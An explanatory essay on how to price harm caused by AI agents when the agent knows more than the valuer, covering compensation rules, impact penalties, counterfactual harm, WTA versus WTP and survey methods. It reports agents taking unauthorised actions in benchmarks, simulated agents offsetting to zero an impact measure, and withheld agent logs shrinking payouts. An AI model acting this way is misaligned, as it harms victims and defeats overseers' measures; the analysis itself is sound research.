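# Valuing the harm an AI agent causes when the agent knows more than the valuer

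## Paying for a loss that only the agent has measured

An AI agent is a software system that acts on someone's behalf with little supervision. It runs programs, edits files, sends messages and changes settings on machines that other people also depend on, and some of those actions harm people who had no say in them. A designer or regulator might allow the agent to act only if everyone it harms receives full compensation. An outsider then has to price the harm, because otherwise the agent, or the company that profits from it, would decide how much it owes. But the agent often knows more about the damage than the outsider can find out, because it has the logs of what it touched, while the outsider sees only what visibly went wrong. Welfare economics and the law of damages have dealt with versions of this problem for decades, but research on AI agents has only recently begun to produce evidence.

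Tests show fairly clearly that agents do cause such damage. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks and recorded an unauthorised action, such as a message to the wrong recipient, in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs. The rate was still 12.8% among runs that achieved the user's goal, and it reached 38.8% on tasks with ambiguous instructions. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) reports a wider gap between completion and safety for coding agents, which completed over 95.1% of their tasks on average but finished the job without unintended harm in only 37.0% of runs. The first benchmark builds a trap into every task and the second uses a curated set, so neither rate can be applied to everyday use. Both also count harmful runs without putting a monetary value on the harm, which compensation requires.

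### A floor under each person

The no-one-worse-off constraint lets an agent act only if each affected person ends up at least as well off as they would have been without the act, counting any compensation they receive. Economists more often use a weaker standard, the Kaldor-Hicks test. *Tort Damages* (Arlen, 1998), a survey of the economics of accident compensation, says that a change passes this test as an improvement if those who benefit could compensate the losers in money and still be better off. The test does not require them to pay that compensation.

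Suppose an act brings its operator a gain G, and let Lᵢ be the smallest payment that would leave person i as well off as if the act had not happened. The act passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if G exceeds the sum of all the Lᵢ. It satisfies the no-one-worse-off constraint if each person i receives a payment cᵢ of at least Lᵢ. An act that gains $100 and costs a stranger $60 passes the first test even if the stranger gets nothing, but fails the second until the stranger is paid at least $60. If the operator pays everyone in full and still profits, the act passes both, because G exceeds the total payments, which are at least the total losses. The stricter rule is attractive because it gives a self-interested operator reason to avoid acts that destroy more than they create. But this works only if the payments match the true losses. If they are too low, an operator can profit from an act that fails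 both tests.

Computer scientists have written the same pair of standards into optimisation problems. *Multi-Agent Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) covers advice for people who want a better score from an algorithm, where one person's change can affect others' scores. In one version of the problem, the advice must raise the sum of everyone's scores, and in another it must lower nobody's. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) adds a welfare floor for each person to the problem of choosing how an AI model should affect a population. One suggested floor requires that nobody do worse than under a random model. The paper also shows that the floor works like a weighted sum of welfare with extra weight on whoever needs protecting.

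Any such floor needs a reference point, and a random model is an odd one for a person whose computer has stopped working. For accident law, Arlen says that victims must be no worse off than they would have been "otherwise", and that what "otherwise" means depends on who held which rights to begin with. Negligence law, for example, makes only careless injurers pay. That rule leaves nobody worse off if people start with a right only against unreasonable risks, but it leaves the victims of careful injurers worse off if people start with a right to be free of any risk from the injurer. So people's entitlements must be settled before the constraint can be applied.

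Money may also be unable to make up for some losses. *Cost-benefit analysis* lets gains offset losses once both have a price, and *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) objects that a large gain in entertainment convenience should not automatically cancel the destruction of a community's health or autonomy. The objection is strongest against Kaldor-Hicks, because there the gains and losses belong to different people. It also has some force against paid compensation. If no sum would leave the victim as well off as before, Lᵢ has no finite value and the constraint, read strictly, forbids the act.

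### Side effects, and how agents learned to cancel them

AI safety researchers arrived at the comparison with "otherwise" from a different problem, which was how to get an agent to do its task without damaging its surroundings. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by collecting a numerical reward, a designer can usually write down a reward for the task, but listing everything the agent should leave alone is much harder. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes the usual shortcut, which is to penalize large changes. People have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so the penalty roughly substitutes for the missing list. Commercial developers now share this concern. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, lists controlling side effects among the ways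 to limit the impact of a model's errors.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split the penalty into a baseline state and a measure of how far the world has moved from it. At each step the agent receives

r − β · d(actual state, baseline state),

where r is the reward for the task, d the distance and β a number that sets how heavily the distance counts. The baseline turned out to be treacherous. If it is the state in which the agent started, the agent gains by preventing change of any kind. In one of the paper's toy worlds, a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant, it takes a dish off the belt before a hungry customer can eat it.

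The natural fix is to compare the world with what would have happened had the agent done nothing. This removes the agent's reason to meddle with the sushi but creates a new problem called offsetting, in which the agent undoes or balances an effect so that the measure reads zero. In a second toy world, a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken had the agent done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. The simulated agents lifted the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt. Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a hypothetical agent that cures cancer and then keeps the annual number of deaths at what it would have been without the cure.

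Some offsetting is good. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again, or the wind may knock over a vase inside. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) separates good offsetting from bad by whether the effect being offset was part of the task. Saving the vase on the belt was the agent's task, so undoing that is bad, whereas leaving the door open was no part of going shopping. A baseline that restarts at every step removes the incentive for both kinds of offsetting. Lindner and colleagues called offsetting "still an unsolved problem" in 2021, and *Low impact agency* (2023) suggests that some short-term offsetting may be desirable.

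Compensation is also a form of offsetting, in which the agent causes a loss and the operator pays for it. If the payment equals the loss, this is the good kind of offsetting, like closing the door. If it equals only the *measured* loss, the debt is still recorded as settled, but the victim bears the rest. Measurement errors therefore matter more here than in the older work on side effects, where the penalty is subtracted from the agent's reward and goes to nobody. An error in d there distorts the agent's behaviour but leaves no one short of money. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) says that baselines in that literature serve to measure impact and constrain behaviour. Under a duty to compensate, the baseline also determines what a particular person is owed.

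### Harm as a comparison with the but-for world

Philosophers and lawyers mostly define an act as harming a person if that person would have been better off without it. The situation without the act is called the but-for world. Nobody can observe it, so any claim about the size of a harm rests on a model of what would have happened.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, made this precise with causal models, which are systems of equations that describe how each variable depends on others and can therefore answer "what if" questions. They compare the act a with a default action ā, such as giving a placebo. If the person's utility is U, the harm, given what in fact happened, is the expected value of

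max{0, U(outcome under ā) − U(actual outcome)}.

The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment 80% survive, but by this definition Treatment 1 harms no one, while Treatment 2 harms the 10% of patients who die of it and would have lived untreated. Telling the two apart requires knowing what would have happened to each patient without treatment, which an outside valuer usually lacks the information to determine.

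Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, replace the default action with a default utility, a level of wellbeing below which an outcome can count as harm, and use a more refined notion of cause than the plain but-for test. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern turn this into a number. If an act, rather than some alternative, caused outcome o rather than o′, and d is now the default utility, the harm relative to that alternative is

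max{0, min(d, U(o′)) − U(o)},

and the harm of the act is the largest such figure over the alternatives. With recovery as the default, and the effects of the treatments independent of one another, Treatment 1 now harms 16% of patients and Treatment 2 harms 20%. Their complaint about the rival definition is that "no treatment" makes a poor default, since a doctor who treats nobody would then harm nobody.

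The dispute matters for compensation because the default decides what the victim may claim. Beckers and colleagues give the case of a self-driving car that steers into a safety fence, injuring its driver Bob, because hitting the stationary car ahead would have injured him more. Bob ended up better off than if the car had done nothing, but he insists that with a warning he could have swerved and escaped unhurt. The definitions agree in simpler cases. If an agent broke a system that would have kept working had the agent left it alone, both formulas give the whole drop in the victim's position.

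### The parties, the quantities and the clinic

Compensation involves four parties. The agent causes the loss. The operator, a person or company, runs the agent, gains from its acts and normally pays for its harms. The victim bears the loss, and the valuer, an outside person, body or system, puts a price on it. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, analyses AI agents through the economics of delegation, where the classic difficulty is that whoever does the work knows more than whoever ordered it. He doubts that conventional monitoring will suffice for systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. In the compensation problem, the agent also knows more than the valuer, and the operator may not want to close this gap because it can save money if the agent stays silent.

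Three quantities describe what these parties know and do:

- L, the true loss, is the smallest payment that would leave the victim as well off as if the act had not happened.
- E, the agent's estimate, is what the agent itself expects or knows the loss to be, whether or not it discloses the figure.
- A, the assessed loss, is the valuer's figure, on which compensation depends.

When the operator pays A for a loss of L, the shortfall is L − A. If the shortfall is positive, the act has broken the no-one-worse-off constraint, even if the paperwork is correct. The agent's estimate of the loss, E, can differ from L because the agent may have a perfect log of the files it overwrote but a poor idea of what they were worth to their owner.

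In an invented example, an agent changes computer systems that several organisations share. The change gains its operator $120,000 and takes a clinic's booking service down for four days. In half of such cases, the outage is the only harm and the loss is $20,000. In the other half, the change also silently corrupts patient records, and the loss is $180,000. Outsiders see the same four-day outage either way, but the agent can tell from its records which case it is, so E equals L. For simplicity, the clinic is the only victim and was entitled to a working service and intact records.

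A valuer who looks only at the outage will assess $20,000. One who knows the odds can do better and assess the average, $100,000.

| What happened | True loss L | Shortfall if A = $20,000 | Shortfall if A = $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage only | $20,000 | $0 | −$80,000 |
| Outage and corrupted records | $180,000 | $160,000 | $80,000 |

If the operator pays the average loss, overpayments and underpayments cancel over many cases, at least as long as the agent does not use its records to choose its acts. But the clinic with corrupted records is still left $80,000 worse off. In that case the operator pays $100,000 and keeps $20,000 of its gain, although the loss it caused is $60,000 larger than the whole gain. The act is profitable even though it fails both the no-one-worse-off constraint and the Kaldor-Hicks test.

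### Three sources of shortfall

A shortfall can come from the wrong measure of loss, from errors of estimation, or from facts that the agent or operator did not disclose. This division is a convenient way of ordering the subject, with no claim to be an established theory. It does add up, however. Let M be the figure that a faultless valuer would reach with the chosen measure and all the facts, and D the figure that the same valuer would reach with the same measure and only the disclosed facts. Then

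L − A = (L − M) + (M − D) + (D − A).

The term L − M is the error from using the wrong measure. A valuer might ask what the clinic would have paid to avoid the outage when the constraint requires the amount the clinic would accept to bear it, or might count repair bills and leave out appointments that patients never rebooked. More data about the outage can't correct this error, because the valuer is measuring the wrong thing.

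D − A is estimation error, which can come from a small sample, a bad comparison or an arithmetic mistake. Such errors can make the estimate too high or too low. If they do both evenly, they tend to cancel out over many claims, though this does little to help the victim of a large error.

M − D is what non-disclosure costs the victim. It can also be negative, as it is for a clinic that suffers only an outage and receives the average. Unlike with the other terms, the party who could correct it is often the party who pays. An operator whose agent's records show only an outage has reason to produce them, because they reduce the bill from $100,000 to $20,000. If the records show corruption, the operator saves $80,000 by withholding them. The terms can overlap in practice, since a hidden fact can also lead a valuer to choose the wrong measure. In the clinic example, though, the measure is right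 and the valuer who assesses $100,000 makes no mistake with the visible facts, so M − D accounts for the entire $80,000. A better survey or a more careful accountant would not reduce it, because neither would reveal anything beyond the four-day outage.

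## What a victim would accept and what a victim would pay

Even when the agent hides nothing, a valuer can set compensation too low by basing it on what the victim would have paid to prevent the harm. Economists call that sum willingness to pay (WTP). The no-one-worse-off constraint requires compensation based on willingness to accept (WTA), the least the victim would take in exchange for bearing the harm. The two sums are nearly equal for a broken office printer, but WTA can be many times WTP for a home or a medical history. When it is, a valuer who uses WTP leaves most of the loss with the victim.

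### Hicks's two measures

The British economist John Hicks, whose name is in the Kaldor-Hicks test, gave both sums a formal definition. Let u(y, q) be a person's wellbeing when she has income y and lives in circumstances q, and suppose an act worsens those circumstances from q₀ to q₁. The compensating variation, CV, is the payment that returns her to her starting point:

u(y + CV, q₁) = u(y, q₀).

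The equivalent variation, EV, is the amount of money whose loss would have hurt her exactly as much as the act did:

u(y − EV, q₀) = u(y, q₁).

When an act harms the victim, her compensating variation (CV) is the least she would accept as compensation, or her willingness to accept (WTA). Her equivalent variation (EV) is the most she would have paid to prevent the harm. For an improvement the match reverses, and CV is the most she would pay to get it. The true loss L is the same quantity as CV, so for a harm L is her WTA.

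The two measures also make different assumptions about rights. WTP is what the victim would pay to prevent the harm if the agent were free to cause it, while WTA assumes that she could have refused. *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* (Horowitz and McConnell, 1999) describes the ratio of WTA to WTP as a measure of the consequences of assigning a property right to one side or the other. In its example, if WTA is about seven times WTP, roughly seven times as much land escapes development when the public holds the development rights as when the public has to buy them from landowners.

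A small model shows where the gap comes from. Take a person with an income of 100, in thousands of dollars. Her wellbeing is ln(income) + v while she keeps a certain possession and ln(income) once it is gone, so v measures how much the possession matters to her. Her WTP solves ln(100 − WTP) + v = ln(100), which gives

WTP = 100(1 − e^−v).

Her WTA solves ln(100 + WTA) = ln(100) + v, which gives

WTA = 100(e^v − 1).

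Dividing WTA by WTP leaves e^v, so the gap widens as the possession matters more.

| v | WTP | WTA | Shortfall if the operator pays WTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln 1.1 | 9.1 | 10 | 0.9 |
| ln 2 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| ln 10 | 90 | 900 | 810 |

The victim's choices in this table are rational. Each dollar she pays to save the possession hurts more than the one before because she has less money left, and each dollar she receives for losing it is worth less to her than the one before. Her WTP can't exceed her income, but her WTA has no upper limit.

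A wide gap between WTA and WTP can also make the two halves of the Kaldor-Hicks test give opposite results. Kaldor's half, the hypothetical compensation already described, depends on the losers' WTA. Hicks's half passes an act if the losers could not have paid the gainers to refrain, which depends on the losers' WTP. Suppose an act brings its operator 200 and costs someone the possession in the bottom row. The act fails Kaldor's half because the operator could not pay her 900 and still profit, but it passes Hicks's half because she could not have paid 200 to stop it. Hammitt (2015), in *Implications of the WTP–WTA Disparity for Benefit–Cost Analysis*, argues that such conflicts are an old ambiguity in the test which a large disparity makes more frequent. Where the gains and losses fall on different people, he would rather debate openly whether the benefits to some justify the harms to others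 than let a technical dispute about valuation obscure that question. A designer who adopts the no-one-worse-off constraint has already answered it in the victim's favour, and that answer implies using WTA.

Market price is a third candidate, and it works for some losses. Someone who owns a thing and has not sold it presumably wants at least the going price for it, allowing for the trouble of selling, so the price is roughly a minimum for her WTA. If she can buy an identical replacement, her WTA is also at most the price plus the full expense and trouble of replacing it. A valuer can therefore use a shop's listed price for a destroyed laptop, as long as the valuation also includes the time lost in replacing it. For a family home or ten years of correspondence, the market price is only a minimum, although courts often award it anyway. Legal scholars have argued over whether this is a reason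 to pay landowners more than market value when the state takes their property.

### How much of the gap standard theory explains

In 1976 the economist Robert Willig gave conditions under which economists can rely on consumer's surplus to estimate what a price change costs consumers. Consumer's surplus is an area under the demand curve, and economists can calculate it from purchases alone. *Expected Consumer's Surplus as an Approximate Welfare Measure* restates his conditions. The surplus is close to the exact figure when the price change is small, or when demand for the good responds little to income.

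The model above gives the same result. Suppose the person spends a tenth of her income on heating, the price of heating rises by 22%, and she keeps spending a tenth. Her wellbeing falls by 0.1 × ln 1.22, or about 0.02. Substituting this for v gives a WTP of 1.97 and a WTA of 2.01. These differ by 2%, which is less than the error in most estimates of demand. So when an agent only makes something slightly more expensive for many people, the choice between WTP and WTA matters little.

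Later economists extended the analysis from prices to quantities, such as the loss of a park. Hanemann (1991), in *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, showed that the gap can be large for quantities, though many readers had taken it to be small, as it is for prices. For a fixed change in quantity, the gap depends on the income elasticity of demand for the good divided by the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily other things that money buys can replace the good. If substitution is easy, this ratio is small and WTA stays near WTP. If substitution is nearly impossible, losing the good may be irreparable though gaining it would be moderately valuable, and WTA can be enormous even for a person with ordinary preferences.

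The trouble with Hanemann's explanation is that hardly anyone has measured elasticities of substitution for parks or clean air, so it is difficult to refute. Horowitz and McConnell (2000), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay and the Income Effect*, found a way around this by using a relation due to the economist Robert Sugden. Imagine that someone receives a sum equal to her WTA without losing anything. The most she would now pay to avoid the loss is exactly that sum, because paying it puts her back where she began, and by the definition of WTA that is as good as keeping the money and bearing the loss. Write f(y) for her WTP at income y. Then

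f(y + WTA) = WTA.

Treating f as a straight line over this range turns the equation into

extra WTP per extra dollar of income ≈ 1 − WTP/WTA.

A ratio of 3 between WTA and WTP implies that a person who wins $100 would spend another $67 of it on the good, which in experiments is often a coffee mug. Across all the studies the two economists had collected, the implied spending averaged 86 cents of each extra dollar. They also converted this figure into income elasticities, the percentage change in WTP for a 1% change in income, which ranged from 80 for health and safety to over 3,000 for lotteries. Direct estimates in the literature rarely reach 1.

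The formula is only an approximation when the sums are large, but approximation error can't explain the difference between 1 and 80. The result rules out less than it may seem to. In the log model the income elasticity is exactly 1, yet the ratio is still 2, because the person would give up half her income to keep the possession. Standard theory can explain a wide gap for a major loss in someone's life, but not for the loss of a mug.

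### Mugs, tokens and practice rounds

The psychological explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from what they have now, and that losing something weighs more than gaining it. Psychologists call this loss aversion, and economists call the extra value that ownership seems to create the endowment effect. The best-known evidence is Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler's *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (1990). In one of its markets, 22 of 44 students received a university mug, and everyone could then trade. Since chance had decided who got a mug, about half the mugs, or 11, should have changed hands, but each of the four rounds produced only one to four trades. The typical seller wanted $5.25, while the typical buyer offered less than $3.

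A further experiment controlled for the income effect by adding "choosers", who owned no mug but could pick either a mug or a sum of money at each price. Choosers and sellers both end up with either the mug or the cash, so differences in wealth cannot explain a gap between their valuations. The median seller still demanded $7.12, while the median chooser valued the mug at $3.12 and the median buyer at $2.87. Horowitz and McConnell note that when the same researchers had people trade tokens with a fixed cash value, WTA and WTP did not differ significantly.

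Plott and Zeiler challenged this reading in 2005. They suspected that participants had misunderstood the task, for instance by haggling. So they combined precautions that earlier experimenters had used separately: anonymity, training, paid practice, and a procedure that rewards honest answers. In that procedure, a seller names her lowest price, the experimenter draws a price at random, and she sells at the drawn price if it is at least as high as her own. Naming a false price can only make her miss a sale she would have wanted or sell for less than she would accept. With these controls, the gap for mugs disappeared. Plott and Zeiler concluded that such gaps are "symptomatic of subjects' misconceptions about the nature of the experimental task".

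Isoni, Loomes and Sugden replied in 2011 that a marked gap had persisted under the same controls in the practice rounds, which used lotteries. Their new experiments again found no gap for mugs and a gap for lotteries. Plott and Zeiler answered that the practice rounds served to train people and were therefore poor evidence about settled preferences. The exchange makes the endowment effect for mugs look fragile, but it does not give a valuer grounds to treat every gap as confusion.

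Two other accounts also explain the gap between WTA and WTP without loss aversion. Lunn and Lunn compared each person's buying and selling prices with the sum at which she was indifferent between the good and cash. People who cared little for the good raised their selling price the most in proportion to that sum, and people who cared a great deal lowered their buying price the most. This pattern fits traders who hope for a good deal over a series of encounters better than it fits people who are averse to losses. *Value and Outcome Uncertainty as Explanations for the WTA vs WTP Disparity* points instead to uncertainty about what a good is worth. Everyone knows what a dollar is worth, so WTA and WTP for a dollar must be equal, but a person who isn't sure what she is giving up may ask for more in case it turns out to be valuable.

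That last explanation is relevant to harm by an agent because the clinic may not know which records the agent corrupted or whether anyone will need them. Its asking price could include a premium for this uncertainty. The agent could remove the premium by disclosing what it knows, but the information itself might raise or lower the price.

### How large the gap is

Horowitz and McConnell's 2002 review covers 45 studies and 208 experiments on goods from chocolates to nuclear waste sites. The mean ratio of willingness to accept to willingness to pay was 7.17 and the median was 2.60, so a minority of very high ratios pulls the mean up. They excluded a ratio of 2,858 from a study of sandwiches contaminated with salmonella, which would have raised the mean further.

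| Type of good | Experiments | Mean WTA/WTP |
|---|---|---|
| Public or non-market goods | 46 | 10.41 |
| Health and safety | 32 | 10.06 |
| Ordinary private goods | 59 | 2.92 |
| Lotteries | 25 | 2.10 |
| Earlier or later receipt of money or goods | 39 | 1.95 |

The less a good resembles something sold in a shop, the higher the ratio of what people would accept for it to what they would pay. Weak methods do not seem to explain the high ratios. Experiments with real money did not produce significantly lower ratios than hypothetical questions did, and students, who are the usual laboratory subjects, showed smaller gaps than the general public. Experiments with extreme selling prices may also be less likely to be published, which would make the published averages too low.

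Tunçel and Hammitt (2014), in *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity*, confirmed the pattern across goods in a later set of studies, but found smaller gaps. Their average ratio was 3.28, with 5.09 for health and safety and 6.23 for environmental goods. They analysed the logarithm of the ratio, which reduces the influence of extreme results, so part of the difference from Horowitz and McConnell's 7.17 may be due to the averaging method. They also found smaller gaps in newer studies and where people had experience of valuing the good. Horowitz and McConnell found higher ratios with procedures that reward honesty, while Tunçel and Hammitt found lower ones.

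These figures are mostly reassuring for the clinic, because lost bookings are lost money, and the gap for money is close to zero. But if the agent's change had delayed a patient's treatment or exposed her history, she would have lost the kind of thing for which both reviews report the widest gaps. The error from choosing the wrong measure, L − M, will therefore be concentrated among private individuals and goods without a market.

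A valuer who has only WTP figures cannot find each victim's WTA by multiplying them by three or seven. The result could be about right for the average of a large group, but the constraint protects each person separately, and people with a high WTP are not reliably the ones with a high WTA. Horowitz and McConnell cite two early experiments in which the correlation across people was 0.35 and 0.24. *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept are Probably Less Correlated Than You Think* (Chapman, Dean and colleagues, 2017) reports a correlation slightly below zero among some 3,000 American adults who bought and sold a lottery ticket for real money. It also pools earlier experiments with students, which gave about 0.15 to 0.2. Correlations could be higher for goods on which people hold firm views, such as their homes. Still, a valuer who used a multiplier would overpay some victims and underpay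 others, and could not tell which.

### The price of privacy

Personal data deserves separate treatment because an agent with access to someone's files can expose it in seconds. In *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?* (2019), Winegar and Sunstein surveyed a sample of Americans. The median respondent would pay $5 a month to keep certain data private but would demand $80 a month to give access to it. If an agent exposed such data for a year, a valuer would assess the harm at $60 by willingness to pay and $960 by willingness to accept. The $80 figure is uncertain because it comes from a survey and few people have ever knowingly sold their data. The $5 figure is little more reliable, since some respondents may resent paying for what they regard as already theirs.

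In a newer experiment, such choices depended on what people knew about the risk. Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, offered 610 participants an AI assistant that increased their earnings in a shopping task but used their personal data, which might then leak to a pricing algorithm that would charge them more. A comparison group faced a lottery with the same expected cost but no leak, so any difference between the groups had to come from the leak itself. When participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, about half of each group used the assistant. When they knew only that it was between 10% and 50%, significantly fewer people used the assistant if they faced a leak than if they faced the equivalent lottery.

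The study measured use of the assistant, so it doesn't provide an estimate of the compensation people would require (willingness to accept, or WTA). It does suggest that a vague description of a risk adds to the burden people feel. Participants also bid more than the theoretically optimal amount for a label that would reveal whether a future system handled data safely, contrary to the common finding that people pay little for privacy.

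### A real loss or a mistake to correct

A large WTA could be an accurate report of a large loss. Hanemann shows that consistent preferences can produce one, and Horowitz and McConnell conclude that the high ratios of WTA to WTP seem to reflect true preferences, since they persist with realistic stakes and among the broader public. If losing something hurts more than gaining it pleases, the hurt is part of the harm to the victim. She compares her situation with the one she had before, though she did not choose to, and a payment based on someone else's point of comparison leaves her worse off in her own judgment.

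But people forecast their own feelings badly. Sunstein (2025), in *Willingness To Pay*, treats both willingness to pay and willingness to accept as imperfect proxies for welfare, because people may lack information, have behavioural biases or misjudge how an outcome will feel, especially when they lack experience of the good. A clinic manager may expect to be upset about a lost archive for years and then stop thinking about it within a month. On this view, a valuer should estimate the loss the victim will actually experience. Using an inflated willingness to accept would charge the operator for harm that never occurs, and could block acts that would have left everyone better off.

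Experience seems a natural test of whether the gap between what people would accept and what they would pay is a mistake, because a mistake should fade as people learn, but the evidence is mixed. Horowitz and McConnell describe five experiments with a total of about 60 people, on mugs and contaminated sandwiches, in which the ratio of the two amounts fell significantly between the early and middle rounds. Later work by the same experimental group found that the fall depended on the type of auction, and other studies found no fall. Even a clear decline would help a valuer only a little, because someone whose records an agent has corrupted doesn't get repeated practice at valuing the loss.

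How to treat a high WTA seems to depend on why it is high. If a victim asks for more because she doesn't know what she has lost, the valuer should inform her and ask again. If she asks for more because nothing she could buy would replace it, the figure is the loss and the operator should pay it. She may also be bargaining. Laboratory procedures can't remove that after the event, because they work by letting people decline a trade, and the victim of a completed act can no longer decline. In doubtful cases the constraint favours the higher figure, because it forbids shortfalls and permits overpayment. Whoever wants to reduce a WTA as biased therefore ought to show that the bias occurs in that kind of case, not just that such biases exist.

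Whittington, Adamowicz and Lloyd-Smith observe that most researchers remain reluctant to ask willingness-to-accept (WTA) questions because they doubt the reliability of the answers, even though these questions seem the most reasonable choice for a growing number of policy problems. The same doubts led expert panels to recommend willingness-to-pay (WTP) questions in surveys. WTP answers may well be more stable, but they underestimate the harm when the loss is large.

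### Why harm to poorer people looks cheap

In the log model, both measures are proportional to income. If two people would miss a possession equally but one has a tenth of the other's income, her WTP is also a tenth of the other's. This happens even if everyone considers her equally important, because WTP is measured in dollars and she has fewer of them. Bar-Gill's *Willingness to Pay* treats WTP as relevant only as a proxy for people's preferences or utilities, and considers such wealth effects the core of the complaint that it is a bad proxy.

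An agent that looks for the cheapest way to complete its task will find this difference even if no one tells it to. Suppose it has to cut the power to one of two households. The first has an income of $20,000 and runs a medical device, so v = ln 10. The second has an income of $200,000 and would suffer some inconvenience, so v = ln 1.25.

| | Income | WTP to avoid the cut | WTA to bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
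| Household with the medical device | $20,000 | $18,000 | $180,000 |
| Household without it | $200,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 |

If the operator must pay what a victim would pay to avoid the harm (WTP), the agent minimises the bill by cutting off the poorer household's medical device. That household receives $18,000, which is $162,000 less than full compensation. If the operator must pay what a victim would accept for the harm (WTA), the agent instead cuts off the richer household, which receives $50,000 and is fully compensated. WTP ranks the two harms in the opposite order to WTA because it cannot exceed the victim's income, however much is at stake.

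Using WTA does not remove the effect. If both households have the same v, harming the poorer one again costs a tenth as much under either measure. *Issues with using willingness to pay*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a case from economists' early attempts to value life across countries. People in poor countries had taken on greater risks for less money, so the calculations valued their lives at a fraction of those in rich countries. These figures are a form of WTA, because the people were accepting money for risk. Full compensation at WTA ensures that a poor victim ends up no worse off, but it still allows an agent to send her most of the disruption. A designer who objects to that needs a rule about how harms may be distributed, which no correction to the price will supply.

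### Losses that no sum replaces

Even the largest WTA in the log model is finite, because wellbeing keeps rising with income, however slowly. A small change to the model removes that comfort. Let the person's wellbeing be v − 100/income while she has the possession and −100/income without it. More money still helps her, but its total benefit has a limit. At an income of 100, the same steps as before give

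WTP = 100v/(1 + v) and WTA = 100v/(1 − v).

At v = 0.9 she would pay about 47 to avoid the harm and accept 900 as compensation for it. At v = 1 she would pay 50, but no payment would compensate her. Someone with log preferences and v = ln 2 would also pay 50, but 100 would compensate them. A valuer who knows only that both people would pay 50 cannot tell which of them money could compensate.

Some survey answers look like the second kind. Horowitz and McConnell report that a few researchers discarded respondents who would not accept the trade under any condition, so the average WTA those researchers published is only a lower bound. In one study of safety, 81% of respondents answered this way. Some of them may have been protesting against the question, but researchers who drop all such respondents cannot tell the protesters from those who meant their answer.

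The clearest cases are death and severe injury. D'Antoni and Tabbach (2013), in *Inadequate Compensation and Multiple Equilibria*, point out that damages for a death go to the victim's dependents and heirs, and that most victims of severe injury would not regard any award as equal to their bodily integrity. Many economists consider this unfortunate but don't think it weakens incentives, because an injurer who pays for the whole harm has enough reason to be careful no matter who receives the money.

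D'Antoni and Tabbach show where this reasoning fails. Suppose an injurer can prevent a fatal accident for 20, the victim can prevent it for 40, and the injurer owes 100 if it happens. The injurer should take the precaution, since it costs him less. But the victim knows that the 100 will never reach her, so she may spend the 40 to protect herself. The injurer, expecting this, spends nothing and pays nothing. If money could repair the harm, compensation a little above 60 would prevent this outcome, because the victim's remaining loss would be less than the 40 it costs her to avoid it. Similarly, people who expect an agent to cause losses that money can't repair may keep duplicate records or avoid shared systems, and no claim for damages will include those costs. Where compensation is impossible, D'Antoni and Tabbach suggest regulating the injurer's conduct directly, or making a careless injurer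 liable for the victim's precautions. They doubt the liability rule is practical, since it would impose liability where no accident had occurred.

The constraint's ban on acts that cause such losses is harder to apply to risks, because people do accept money for a small chance of losing things they would never sell. No sum is enough to compensate the person for whom v = 1 for losing her possession. But if an act has only a probability p of destroying it, and she receives payment beforehand whatever happens, a payment of 100p/(1 − p) leaves her expected wellbeing unchanged. For a 1% risk that is about 1, which she could reasonably accept, although it won't compensate her if the loss occurs. For a 10% risk it is about 11. The right payment therefore depends on p, and the agent may have the better estimate of it. If the agent knows that the risk is 10% and she agrees to a price for 1%, she receives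 less than a tenth of what she would have required.

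## Surveys that price losses with no market

A fisherman who loses a season's catch to an oil spill can show what the fish would have sold for, and a hotel can compare its takings with those of a normal year. But a person who never visits the coast may still value its being unspoiled, and economists can't infer how much from anything she buys. They call what she loses when it is ruined passive-use value. Similarly, a patient whose medical history leaks never bought its secrecy, so no purchase shows what it was worth to her. To estimate such losses in money, economists use contingent valuation, a survey in which people choose between a described change and a stated sum of money. The method is called contingent because the answers depend on the description.

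### From a description to a total

The researchers begin by describing the injury, including how long recovery will take and which similar things remain intact. They then need to give people a believable reason to pay. Nobody can vote to undo a spill, so most studies offer a programme that would prevent the next one. People also have to find the method of payment plausible, and a one-off tax often works.

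When asked an open question such as "What is the most you would pay?", people may name a huge sum to make a point, because they won't have to pay it. Researchers therefore choose a few prices, assign one to each respondent at random and ask whether she would vote for the programme at that price. If the government can compel everyone to pay once the programme goes ahead, and the respondent believes her vote might count, she does best by voting yes if the programme is worth the price to her and no otherwise.

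Random assignment makes the groups alike, so the share voting yes at each price estimates the share of the population willing to pay at least that much. Suppose 70% vote yes at $10, 50% at $50 and 20% at $100. The Turnbull estimate converts these shares into a cautious average by counting each person at the lowest amount consistent with the votes.

| Most the person would pay | Share of people | Counted as | Contribution to the average |
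|---|---|---|---|
| Less than $10 | 30% | $0 | $0 |
| $10 to just under $50 | 20% | $10 | $2 |
| $50 to just under $100 | 30% | $50 | $15 |
| $100 or more | 20% | $100 | $20 |

The contributions add up to $37. In general, if the prices in rising order are t₁ to t_K, the shares voting yes are s₁ to s_K, and s_(K+1) is zero, then

lower-bound mean = the sum over k of t_k × (s_k − s_(k+1)).

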